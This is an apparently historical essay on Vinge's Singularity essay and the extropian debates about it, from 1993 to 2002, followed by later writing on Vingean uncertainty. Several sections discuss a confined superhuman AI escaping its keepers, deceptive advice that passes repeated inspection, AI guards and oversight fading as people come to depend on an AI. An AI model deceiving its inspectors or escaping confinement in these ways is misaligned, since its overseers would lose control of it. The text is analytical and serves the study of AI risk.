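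Repeated inspection works less well against deliberate deception than against accidental errors. Drexler calculated that if each test misses one error in a thousand, twenty tests in series make undetected errors so rare that one could assemble an object the size of the Earth with little chance of a misplaced atom. This holds for accidental errors if the tests fail independently. But when a clever mind has composed its advice to pass inspection, whatever deceives one inspector may well deceive the other nineteen. Drexler recognized this difference, writing that defending against intelligent opponents is far harder than coping with nature or clumsy users, and that no fixed wall would withstand "large-scale, organized malice".

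Vinge did not report Drexler's better answer, which was to have one AI system guard another. The guard can think as fast as the system it confines, so the slowness of the human keepers no longer matters. But someone needs a reason to trust the guard before it starts work, much as Good's machine had to be docile before it could tell people how to control it. Confinement cannot provide that reason, because confinement depends on the guard. Establishing trust in the guard may still be a smaller problem, since a machine that only has to judge advice might be simpler than one that has to invent it.

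### Faster minds and better minds

The prisoner in the house is only a fast human. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and thought that strong superhumanity would be "more than cranking up the clock speed" on a mind like ours. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. At a million to one, those years would pass in under nine hours, but the mind would presumably still be a dog's. Vinge added that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" before the speeding-up might be different. This aside, which the magazine version lacks, explains the distinction. The difference in kind comes from how a mind is organised, and speed becomes valuable once the organisation is good enough.

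Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, though in the magazine version he changed "most" to "many". He did not explain why. One likely reason is that a fast human is easy to imagine. A novelist can write one as a character, and an engineer can estimate the hardware. Drexler had made such an estimate, allotting one microscopic computer to each of the brain's quadrillion or so synapses and adding memory and wiring. He found that a working model of the brain would fit into a cubic centimetre and could run a million times faster than the original. This is exactly what Vinge meant by weak superhumanity, and he may have taken his ratio from Drexler's estimate.

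The dog example shows that speed does not improve every mind, but not that there is a level as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. Humans can write down, teach and build on what they learn, and they went from the first farms to spacecraft with brains that had hardly changed. A fast human with a library and 100,000 years to think might therefore get much further than the comparison suggests. It might even work out how to do the rewiring, and weak superhumanity would then lead to strong. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, though the difference seemed "profound" to him.

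Vinge chose the easier case for the keepers when he made his prisoner a fast human. If they cannot hold a mind whose thoughts they could follow given enough time, they should expect to do worse with one whose reasons they might never understand. But another part of the argument is weaker for a mind of the second kind. A speeded-up human would want to leave the house because humans do not like being locked up. The less human a mind is, the less we can use our own feelings about captivity to predict what it would want.

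### The prisoner's motive

Vinge never argued that the mind would want its freedom. He told his readers to imagine themselves confined, so they assumed that it would. This assumption is reasonable for a mind copied from a human brain, like Drexler's cubic-centimetre model, but it needs an argument if engineers designed the mind from scratch.

Vinge also gave a reason to doubt that a superhuman mind would dislike confinement. Later in the essay, while discussing the dangers of amplifying human intelligence, he wrote that millions of years of evolution have led people to regard competition "in a deadly light", and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign. He did not apply this idea to confinement, but if human hostility is a product of evolution, the dislike of confinement may be too, and a designed mind need not have either.

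One possible repair is that a mind might seek release even if it didn't mind captivity, because most goals are easier to pursue with more freedom. Later writers developed this argument. Drexler came to doubt the whole picture, and in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he traced the usual idea of a superintelligent agent to an idealised model of human decision makers.

Confinement could also fail even if the machine had no wish to escape. Suppose its advice is honest and very good. Its keepers benefit, so they consult it more often and about larger decisions, and they check its advice less because checking has never found a problem. After some years they may depend on it for decisions they no longer understand, and the confinement would then be a formality. Vinge did not make this argument, and it supports a milder conclusion than his. A machine with no wish to escape might also have no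 wish to do harm, and the main danger would be mistakes that people could no longer notice.

The assumption about motive also raises a moral problem, because confining a mind human enough to long for freedom would be cruel. At Vinge's ratio of thinking speeds, a keeper who left for an hour would leave the mind alone for what felt like more than a century. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, but only to consider whether they could escape. Some must also have wondered what right anyone had to confine them.

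### Rules and competition

Vinge's argument against built-in rules is different. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a device clearly less able than "the unfettered versions", and that human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous models. He did not claim that a superhuman mind would break its rules or find a way round them. Even if a machine with rules were perfectly safe, it would not help much, because somebody would build one without them.

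This argument depends on rivalry between people, so it holds even if the machines have no wishes of their own. It would not apply if there were only one builder, or if the builders could rely on each other to keep the same rules.

Vinge did not explain why safe rules must reduce ability. Presumably a rule has to forbid many harmless things to be sure of stopping the harmful ones. Asimov's fictional robots may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. A machine that took this literally could neither recommend an operation that might kill the patient nor advise against it. Drexler gives Vinge some support, writing that an AI system has to form hypotheses, vary them, test them and discard the failures, and that one without any of these abilities would be "stupid, stubborn, or insane". Rules about what a machine may think could therefore greatly reduce its ability.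 Rules about what it may do, applied after it has thought freely, should reduce its ability less, and Drexler's mechanical conscience works this way.

Some restrictions also make a machine more attractive. People pay extra for good brakes, and few businesses would want an adviser that might act against them. So Vinge's premise is true of only some rules, and nobody in 1993 could say whether those were the rules a superhuman mind would need.

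Vinge's argument about competition is also in tension with his reply to Good that an ultraintelligent machine would not be a human tool. If so, it is not obvious why competition should favour building one, since a machine that obeys nobody gives its builders no advantage over their rivals. The argument works only if the builders profit before they lose control, or wrongly expect to keep it. Both are plausible. Vinge wrote of the advantage in "every advance in automation", which suggests a series of profitable steps with no clear point at which anyone gives up control. But the outcome then depends on people being short-sighted or mistaken, and warnings can sometimes change what such people do.

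Competition would also make physical confinement harder to maintain, although Vinge did not say so. If several laboratories held superhuman minds in isolation, the laboratory that checked its mind's advice least carefully would be the first to use it.

### Laws against superhuman machines

Vinge used nearly the same reasoning against prohibition. Even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue. He mentioned stories, citing Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which laws forbid building "a machine in the form of the mind of man". He argued that such laws or customs merely ensure that someone else gets the machines first.

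That reply makes good sense when one country bans the machines and its rivals do not. It works less well when every government is afraid, because the "someone else" would then have to be a cheat or a private builder. The appeal of cheating depends on what the cheat expects. If a superhuman machine would give its owner an advantage, each government has a reason to build one whatever the others do. If they all believe it would destroy its owner along with everyone else, none has a reason to be first, and the danger comes from those who do not believe it. Vinge did not separate these two cases, and his argument, though strong in the first, has little force in the second.

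Drexler had examined the options more thoroughly in chapter 12 of his book. He argued that researchers who refuse to take part leave the work to others, and that a ban in one country or alliance lets another power, perhaps a more repressive one, take the lead. He thought a worldwide treaty more promising but saw two obstacles. A ban on AI would be hard to define, because ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps with no natural stopping point, whereas nuclear weapons require rare isotopes. It would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can find reactors, but AI software is intangible, and nobody could be sure that no laboratory, or in the long run no hacker in a basement, was near a breakthrough. A state that tried to impose a ban by force would have to conquer nuclear powers and then watch the whole world forever.

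This is a better argument than Vinge's because it explains why even frightened governments might not trust each other. It would be weaker if the most capable machines needed large and conspicuous installations, since inspectors would then be in much the same position as they are with reactors. Drexler was discussing whether people could stop the research for good, and he still saw a use for "selective, intelligently targeted delay" while they prepared defences. When Vinge said that a ban "merely" lets someone else get there first, he gave no value to the years it might take them.

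Vinge and Drexler agreed that research would continue but disagreed about what people could do in the meantime. Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because people who feared losing a race might panic. A leader with a wide enough margin could build a safe machine even if a more able one was possible, and Vinge's argument about rules would not apply while the lead lasted.

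Vinge did not answer this in the essay, but the speed he expected suggests an answer. If everything could change within a day or two of the first awakening, a lead of several months might disappear almost at once. Drexler himself warned that with advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". At a million times human speed, a day's lead amounts to about 2,700 years of thought, but a cautious leader could benefit from it only by running its own machine at full speed and acting on what it produced. The leader would have to be confident by then that the machine was safe.

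## How extropians answered the essay, 1993–2002

The extropians were among the essay's most attentive readers, but it is not clear which of them responded first. One surviving archive of their email list, dating from November 2002, has posts from at least July 1998 to April 2002, too late to show how members reacted when the essay was new. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager who believed he could build a superhuman AI himself, wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996. By the end of 1997, Max More and Natasha Vita-More had interviewed Vinge, and the Australian writer Damien Broderick had published *The Spike*, a book about the Singularity.

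### Yudkowsky's welcome for the unknown

A selection of list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserves the argument about speed from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. Human researchers double computer speed about every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that computers as able as people took over the research. Their first doubling would take two years, but they would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so computing power would pass every finite limit within four years. Yudkowsky called this forecast pessimistic because it assumed the machines would get faster but not better at thinking.

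Commenting on Vinge's essay in 1998, he wrote that he could not model the Singularity, and that it might improve "mortal races" or take them apart for their atoms. If the interests of humans and superhuman minds conflicted, he would side with the superhuman minds. He argued that people do not know what is ultimately good, and that superhuman minds would be better able to work it out and act on it. If they exterminated humanity, in his view, they would have reasons that the victims would accept if they were equally intelligent.

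This optimism assumes that questions of value have true answers and that a mind that finds those answers will be motivated by them. Yudkowsky stated the first assumption openly and admitted that if morality was arbitrary, he could be "suicidally wrong". He gave less attention to the second, though a very clever mind might understand what is good for people and still want something else. He later rejected this optimism and became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI.

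Vinge replied that he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comments and that this should make him very careful in judging them. Yudkowsky had presented the Singularity as both good and very nearly inevitable. Vinge pointed out that many of the most persuasive ideologies had made both claims, whether or not they were true.

### Hanson's symposium

By 1998 people had held thousands of conversations about the Singularity, but Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that these ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic for long. He listed 34 people, including himself, and asked them to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to all of them. Anyone could then join a discussion on the extropians list from 6 to 20 September. The web magazine *Extropy Online* published the results in November. In his announcement, Chislenko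 (1998) repeated a description of the Singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview".

Moravec, Drexler and Good were on Hanson's list but did not comment. Neither did Drexler's collaborator Mark Miller. The symposium therefore lacked Drexler and Miller, the two people best placed to answer Vinge's criticism of confinement.

The table shows which of four subjects in Vinge's essay each commentator discussed. "Yes" means the commentator made an argument about the subject, and "briefly" means the commentator gave it at most a sentence or two. "Extinction" means extinction caused by superhuman minds. "Amplification" includes uploading, the proposed copying of a human mind into a computer.

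| Commentator | Unpredictability | Extinction | Confinement | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Benford | briefly | no | no | briefly |
| Nick Bostrom | yes | briefly | no | yes |
| David Brin | briefly | briefly | no | briefly |
| Damien Broderick | yes | no | no | briefly |
| Alexander Chislenko | yes | no | no | briefly |
| Robin Hanson | yes | no | no | yes |
| Peter McCluskey | no | no | no | no |
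| Max More | briefly | no | no | yes |
| Michael Nielsen | yes | no | no | no |
| Mitchell Porter | briefly | no | no | briefly |
| Anders Sandberg | no | no | no | yes |
| Damien Sullivan | yes | briefly | no | briefly |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Discussed at all** | **11** | **4** | **1** | **11** |

Nobody discussed locking up a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky is listed under confinement for his views on built-in rules, which he opposed because he thought they would fail, whereas Vinge had thought they would make a machine uncompetitive. Yudkowsky's concern was that the machine might come to interpret the words of the rules in unexpected ways. For example, a machine ordered to serve humans might decide that robots count as humans. He preferred a machine that derived all its goals by reasoning, and expected it to become inert if the reasoning went wrong. Bostrom and Brin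 suggested giving machines suitable values or a human identity, but a machine that really had these would not need confining.

Many commentators mentioned intelligence amplification, but mostly as a route to superhuman intelligence or a source of growth. Only Yudkowsky compared its dangers with those of AI, and he thought AI was the safer path, whereas Vinge had hoped amplification would be. Yudkowsky expected the first enhanced people to bring perhaps a generation of social upheaval, with a threat of war by nanotechnology, and he thought that building a self-improving AI quickly would avoid both.

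### Whether anything could be predicted

Bostrom, a philosopher, complained that people used "the singularity" for three separate ideas, which he named:

- **Verticality:** technological progress becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates minds more intelligent than humans.
- **Unpredictability:** people living beforehand cannot know what the world will be like afterwards.

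Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability, but it was unclear whether his definition included them all. Bostrom asked what people should say if the first two came true and Unpredictability did not: that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature.

Bostrom thought unpredictability was a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot know what the world will be like after the Singularity, not just that they don't know now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could predict how present actions would affect the world after it. This is a serious objection to Vinge, who had told people that they were free to set the initial conditions, since that advice makes sense only if some conditions have foreseeably better results than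 others. It does not prove the claim false, because the claim could be true even if it left people with nothing useful to do.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought economics would help to predict the behaviour of competing superintelligences. His boldest proposal, the "track hypothesis", was that the future would depend on the values of whoever created the first superintelligence, which would inherit those values, keep them, and arrange matter to satisfy them as fully as possible. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a mind. Forecasters would therefore need to work out what influential people were likely to value when the first superintelligence was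 created.

The track hypothesis depends on the creators giving the machine the values they intended. Bostrom wrote that it could end up with unintended values, "but that presupposes that a serious mistake is made", and then assumed that nobody made one. The worst futures in Vinge's essay would most naturally follow from such a mistake, so Bostrom's forecast is least useful for those futures.

Hanson, an economist, attacked Vinge's comparison between a human facing a superhuman mind and a goldfish facing a human. The comparison treats intelligence as a scale on which no creature can understand one much higher up. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can, and have sciences of computation and the mind that apply to minds unlike their own. Groups of people also understand and manage things too complex for any single member. He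 saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead, not a wall. A mailing-list post from July 1998, *Incomprehensible Minds*, also proposed using existing concepts to imagine a variety of possible minds, and objected that belief in incomprehensible gods made such work seem futile.

Sullivan took Hanson's point further. He wrote that a new computer differs from an old one in speed and memory, but that any computer differs in kind from a wristwatch because it can in principle carry out any computation. People can also work through any procedure step by step, so he saw no reason to believe in thoughts that they could never follow, "given time and data". That condition is a large one, and Sullivan admitted that some ideas might be too big for a human memory to hold. An explanation that took ten thousand years to read would be comprehensible in principle but would not help people who have to act this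 year.

Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the list, accepted the comparison with lower animals. He suggested that even if superhuman minds are to us as we are to insects, people might predict a few simple things about them while missing nearly everything they think. Insects have no understanding in our sense, but a butterfly's instincts amount to a model of the world, which takes it to flowers and away from large animals. The model includes humans as large animals to avoid, and it works, since people do sometimes try to catch butterflies. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have also thrived around humans without predicting much about them.

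This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a great difference in intelligence rules out all prediction. The insects' success is less reassuring, because their models work best for dangers that resemble old ones. A human hand comes at a butterfly much as a bird does, but a mosquito has no instinct for detecting a plan to drain its marsh. Insects also acquired their instincts over many generations in which the unsuccessful died, and humans may not get that many attempts.

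Nielsen, a physicist, began by defining a future event as at least partly predictable if we have grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. Nielsen thought that people could at least rule out some futures, starting with those that break physical laws. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that, under quantum mechanics, no device can copy unknown quantum states. Their proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer scientists had also identified problems that no efficient method can solve, even on a quantum computer. These limits apply to any mind, however intelligent. But we cannot infer from them whether a superhuman mind would leave people alive, and Nielsen was unsure how much anyone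 could predict about society, politics or the economy.

Broderick reported a worry about how the idea was affecting the people who discussed it. Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, had distinguished three versions of the Singularity. In the "Transcension", people become something completely different and unknowable. At the "Inflexion Point", progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The "Prediction Horizon", or wall, is the date after which people now living cannot predict or understand much of what happens.

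Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of these. He complained that many discussions stopped as soon as someone said nobody could predict anything about the later world, much as a believer might end an argument by appealing to the will of God. He also saw people begin to treat the event as an all-powerful destiny and feel helpless. Hanson shared the complaint, adding that many of Vinge's fans scolded anyone who tried to look further ahead, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge did not, but he said that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death".

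### How fast superhuman minds could change the world

Hanson's other objection concerned speed. He imagined an engineer whose only task is to make itself 1% smarter, over and over. Suppose the first improvement takes a month. If each later one is equally hard, every step takes slightly less time than the one before, and an endless series of steps fits into 101 months, about eight and a half years. If each improvement is 1% harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability, so every step takes a month and intelligence grows steadily by about 13% a year. If each improvement is 2% harder, every step takes longer than the one before.

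Hanson expected further improvements to get harder, because people usually make the easiest ones first. Schooling makes students better at learning, but its benefits eventually fall off. Average IQ scores had risen at a steady pace for a century. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up because chips had become harder to design. These cases are reasonable evidence that better tools do not automatically bring runaway growth, but weaker evidence about minds that redesign themselves, because the human brains involved stayed much the same.

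He also argued from economics that a faster or cleverer mind makes some kinds of production cheaper. This raises output once, but does not necessarily make it grow faster from then on.

On the list, Hanson argued that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI and a barely imaginable world could arrive within a billion years. Vinge was unusual in expecting superhuman AI within decades and the barely imaginable world within a few years after that. Hanson took Vinge's reasoning to be that faster processors bring faster progress. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

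Finney answered that computers might still be too weak to matter, and that their combined power might overtake that of all human brains within a few decades. Hanson replied that even if output then grew as fast as computing power, it would double about every two years. That is roughly ten times as fast as the world economy was growing in 1998, but he was not sure it was fast enough to match the growth Vinge described.

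Hanson also disputed Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation. He argued that if the pace of improvement in computers depends on the total amount of thinking in the world, it should have risen as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If the pace depends on the amount of thinking that goes into computer research, doubling the number of researchers should halve the doubling time, which Hanson did not expect. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario. His real reason for believing in the Singularity was that he thought he could create a superhuman AI within five years, given the computing power of one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, though he never got such a project to test this estimate.

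Max More also doubted the speed of the change, mostly because of limits outside the machine. He readily believed that AI could reach human ability. But people already have human intelligence and have not yet produced anything smarter, and he saw no reason why equally able machines should do much better. He argued that a fast machine could do no more than a community of people who divided up the thinking. That is true of work that divides easily, but more doubtful for a single long chain of reasoning, which a thousand people cannot complete a thousand times faster.

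More also argued that even a true superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which change accelerates but does not transform the world overnight.

More's argument bears on confinement, though he did not say so. A mind that needs other people's cooperation to achieve anything is partly confined by that need, even without a box. However, Vinge's prisoner also depended on its keepers, and it got out by giving them advice they wanted. Superintelligences that joined the economy and worked alongside corporations, as More expected them to, would have many opportunities to give such advice. The need for cooperation would slow them down, perhaps by years, but would not necessarily stop them.

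Benford, a physicist and novelist, thought that most of humanity would not take part in the Singularity, and that the few who did would still need physical protection from "outraged humanity". Vinge doubted that they would need it for long, because superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure. The disagreement depends on how long machines would need people to supply and repair them, which neither man estimated.

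Vinge, however, told More that the most likely obstacle was that better hardware might bring only slight gains in software, a point he later added to his essay. He suggested watching how people built the most powerful systems. He would bet against the Singularity if builders kept to methods that specified every step, but if they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, it was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe such systems in animal terms. About fourteen years later, neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming line by line, began to dominate AI research. By Vinge's test, this counts in favour of the Singularity.

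### Vinge's two claims

Vinge opened his replies by reducing his position to two claims. One was that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years. The other was his milder claim that progress would then be harder to understand than before.

In Bostrom's terms, this keeps Superintelligence and a weakened form of Unpredictability. Neither claim includes the human prospects that fill much of the 1993 essay. Vinge called Verticality only a plausible side effect and denied that anything would become infinite. He had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where a simple model fails and people need a more complicated one.

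In a message to the list on 16 September, Vinge added that his two claims left the form of the posthuman world open. For planning, he divided the possibilities into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He also ranked some scenarios, though he called betting on them foolish. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from computing spread over many small devices. His second was no Singularity, because nobody would learn to manage complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and their machines into something like a single organism.

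Hanson answered the same day, "O.K. Uncle." He had hoped that a single author's concept would keep the discussion focused, but now concluded that Vinge meant little more than that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson wrote that Vinge also held dramatic opinions about dates and speed but would not elaborate on or defend them.

This was only partly fair. Vinge had offered a comparison with natural selection as a reason to expect rapid change, and Hanson himself had quoted and criticised it. But it was only an analogy, and in his posts in the published selection Vinge does not answer Hanson's figures on growth. Giving up the stronger claims made Vinge's position easier to defend because it left much less to dispute.

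Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. He told Hanson that Vinge's idea was right but too abstract for anyone to find flaws in it without a specific AI design. In a second message that day, Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it, so facts about the world mattered more than what Vinge had in mind. A week later, Yudkowsky parodied the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In his version, a mathematician saw models break down, an economist saw another revolution like all the others, and Yudkowsky, who loved intelligence, "exalted the Singularity above all other things".

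Another member, Michael Lorrey, suggested that people would never reach the Singularity because it was a horizon that would recede as they became more intelligent and saw further. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it this way, but he still preferred the stronger word "Singularity" because "horizon" suggests that the same person makes the whole journey. The change from embryo to child, for example, is so great that calling the child an enhanced embryo misses most of what happened.

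### Why so few discussed the danger

Vinge gave the most specific warning of the exchange in his reply to Sandberg. He imagined two countries with military programmes to create superhuman minds, each sure that whoever succeeded first would win a final victory. Each would spy on the other with better and better technology until, in the last hours, both took enormous risks. "That might be a real extinction event," he wrote. Elsewhere he said that a slow transition would be far safer and that he hoped for one.

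The commentators gave the subject much less space, apart from Yudkowsky, who was willing to accept the loss. Brin, a novelist trained in physics, argued instead that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that people were doomed without a rapid growth in "sanity and wisdom". He saw the alternatives as self-destruction or a retreat into a more traditional society. He also asked whether people would become obsolete, or could design successors that thought of themselves as human. But he ended by hoping, as a parent would, that these descendants would do better than us, and imagined them deciding that we had been "pretty good for souped-up cavemen".

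Optimism about technology explains some of this. Broderick devoted much of his comment to defending very long lives, and compared people who saw value in death to prisoners who dare not escape. None of the thirteen comments discusses confining an AI. Bostrom treated unintended values as the result of a mistake and did not pursue the point. But Hanson, Nielsen and More were among the most sceptical contributors, and they did not discuss extinction either, so optimism cannot be the whole explanation.

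Another possible explanation, that a danger nobody can predict gives people nothing to act on, fits the thirteen comments poorly. Yudkowsky did come close to this view on 11 September, when he told the list that he did not ultimately care about the forces that would shape life after the Singularity, since nobody could find out "short of doing it". Sandberg's complaint suggests that others on the list felt the same. But Hanson, Nielsen and Bostrom all thought that people could predict something, and they said little or nothing about extinction. Yudkowsky, who stressed the unknown most, was the only one to discuss extinction at any length. Vinge also thought the outcome was unpredictable, and he still gave warnings.

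For the sceptics, a simpler reason is that they doubted the supposedly dangerous event would happen. More did not think that any single mind could change the world quickly. Nielsen doubted that superintelligent machines would want to dominate people, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He wrote that humans and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth, and that they get along because they mostly want different things. Vinge liked this comparison and supposed that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, but he feared that second-rate and third-rate ones might remain here. Sandberg argued that rivals and early prototypes would prevent any one group from gaining complete control through AI. The United States had built nuclear weapons first but had not been able to stop others from developing them.

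Hanson's framing probably also contributed. In his comment he reduced Vinge's vision to two essential claims: that smarter minds produce still smarter ones faster, and that humans could not comprehend them. His long summary of the essay included the goldfish and the merging of selves, but not extinction or the prisoner in the house. On the list he again tried to keep the discussion to the concept of the Singularity and the speed of change. People debating whether and how fast the Singularity would happen were unlikely to say much about what to do if it went badly.

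### More's surge and the passive believers

By 2002 discussion of the Singularity had spread beyond the list. Angelica (2002), in *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs*, announced that three sessions at a spring meeting of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, would deal with it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had published an exchange with More two months earlier, was to lead one of them.

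In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil (2002) considered what people meant by "Singularity". More described the prediction wall, a takeover by AI in which "humans have no guaranteed place", and the surge he expected. In the surge, people would become posthuman in stages, some sooner than others, and would probably achieve very long lives before superhuman intelligence. In 1998 he had contrasted the surge with a Singularity, but he now called it one kind of Singularity. He thought the surge would come no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, most likely around the middle of the century. Even this gradual version would lead to lives "largely if not completely incomprehensible" to people today.

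Kurzweil supported the surge with simple mathematics. He assumed that computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. If *W* is the knowledge and *k* a constant, then d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. In Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, the doubling time shrinks as computing power rises, so power grows at a rate proportional to its square and becomes infinite on a definite date. Kurzweil believed from historical data that doubling times had fallen from three years to one over the previous century, so he expected growth to be faster than his basic formula gives, but never infinite.

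He concluded that there would be no wall, because a wall would require infinite change. But people can lose the ability to predict long before that, once change outruns their understanding. Vinge had said as much in 1998, when he denied that anything would become infinite. Kurzweil answered that somebody would always understand what was happening at the time, even if only a superintelligence. People without its abilities would still have to rely on what it told them.

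Max More worried about how believers behaved. He knew of people who hoped to live for centuries but apparently did not exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. He feared that the Singularity would attract similar "Passive Singularitarians", who would treat it as salvation brought about by others. He thought the danger was greatest when people saw the Singularity as inevitable and happening at a single moment. He liked Vinge but thought the essay's talk of throwing away all previous rules "in the blink of an eye" came close to promising a "Future Rapture". More's passive believers felt safe, but they had as little reason to act as the people Sandberg had worried about in 1998, who felt helpless before the Singularity.

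Kurzweil said he shared More's dislike of passivity, and warned that technology could go wrong with "profoundly disturbing consequences". He also thought that stopping progress was essentially impossible, and compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river that the water flows around. That June, Yudkowsky complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002) that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the Singularity and met any suggestion of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". The complaint overlooks Kurzweil's warning, though the river comparison gives it some support. It also shows how much Yudkowsky's own view had changed, since four years earlier he had told the list that he did not ultimately care what shaped life after the Singularity.

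## Whether the outcome can be predicted: risk writers from 2001 to 2026

By 2002 Yudkowsky had stopped expecting a superhuman mind to discover what was good and act on it, and he wanted people to influence the Singularity. To do that, they must be able to predict something about it, as Bostrom had objected to Vinge in 1998. Yudkowsky's 2001 design paper, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the features that would make an AI benevolent and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. Such a project makes sense only if the designers' choices have foreseeable effects.

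He and the writers who followed him kept Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do, but dropped his claim that the outcome is unforeseeable too.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The part of Vinge's argument that risk writers kept goes back to a rejection letter from the magazine editor John Campbell. In a passage that heads the reference entry *Vingean uncertainty*, Vinge recalled trying to write a story about something like the first amplified human. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to think of everything a character thinks of, so the character cannot be cleverer than the author.

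Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote, extends this to real minds. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If it could, it would make those moves itself and play equally well. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves to build a better player than themselves, but they still knew it would try to win.

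Chess ratings show how much the two kinds of prediction can differ. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

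With a gap of 800 rating points, the stronger player should score about 99 points in a hundred games. If the weaker player could guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time, which would be very good, the chance of guessing all forty moves in a game would be about one in a trillion, but the weaker player could still predict the result with near certainty.

Yudkowsky gave an everyday example in his 2008 post *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, even though you cannot predict a single turn. You would be just as confident if your friend had lived on the other side of town. You only need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads.

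One reader replied that there was nothing remarkable in this. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. The heating varies to keep the temperature steady. The comparison is useful because a thermostat has virtually no intelligence. We can predict the result a system will produce when we know what it aims at and have grounds for thinking it can succeed.

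In *Expected Creative Surprises*, another post from October 2008, Yudkowsky argued that when a much better opponent makes a move you thought was poor, you should become more confident of losing, because you have probably missed something. A reader pointed out that an opponent who moved at random would surprise you just as often and leave you just as confident of the result, except that you would expect to win. So you cannot tell who is ahead from surprise alone, unless you already have some reason to think your opponent is strong.

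*Vingean uncertainty* separates the two cases with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. On each turn you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and expect much less from RandomBlue, because your forecasts contain mistakes you can't see. Suppose you always give a total of 2% to moves that are in fact disastrous. Deep Blue will avoid them, but over forty moves RandomBlue has a 55% chance of making at least one. A person who could work out every consequence of each position would not make such forecasts, so the puzzle would not arise for them.

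A reader of Arbital pointed out that anyone with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's computations by hand and so predict its moves exactly. The principle is therefore about prediction within a useful time. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second without a break would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Sullivan made the same reservation in 1998, saying that people could follow any thought "given time and data".

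The principle also has an exception in simple cases such as noughts and crosses, where an ordinary adult already knows the best play and extra intelligence cannot produce a better move. It is hard to say how much of real life is like chess and how much is like noughts and crosses. A superhuman mind might find military strategies that no human has imagined, but it would not find a cleverer way to add two numbers.

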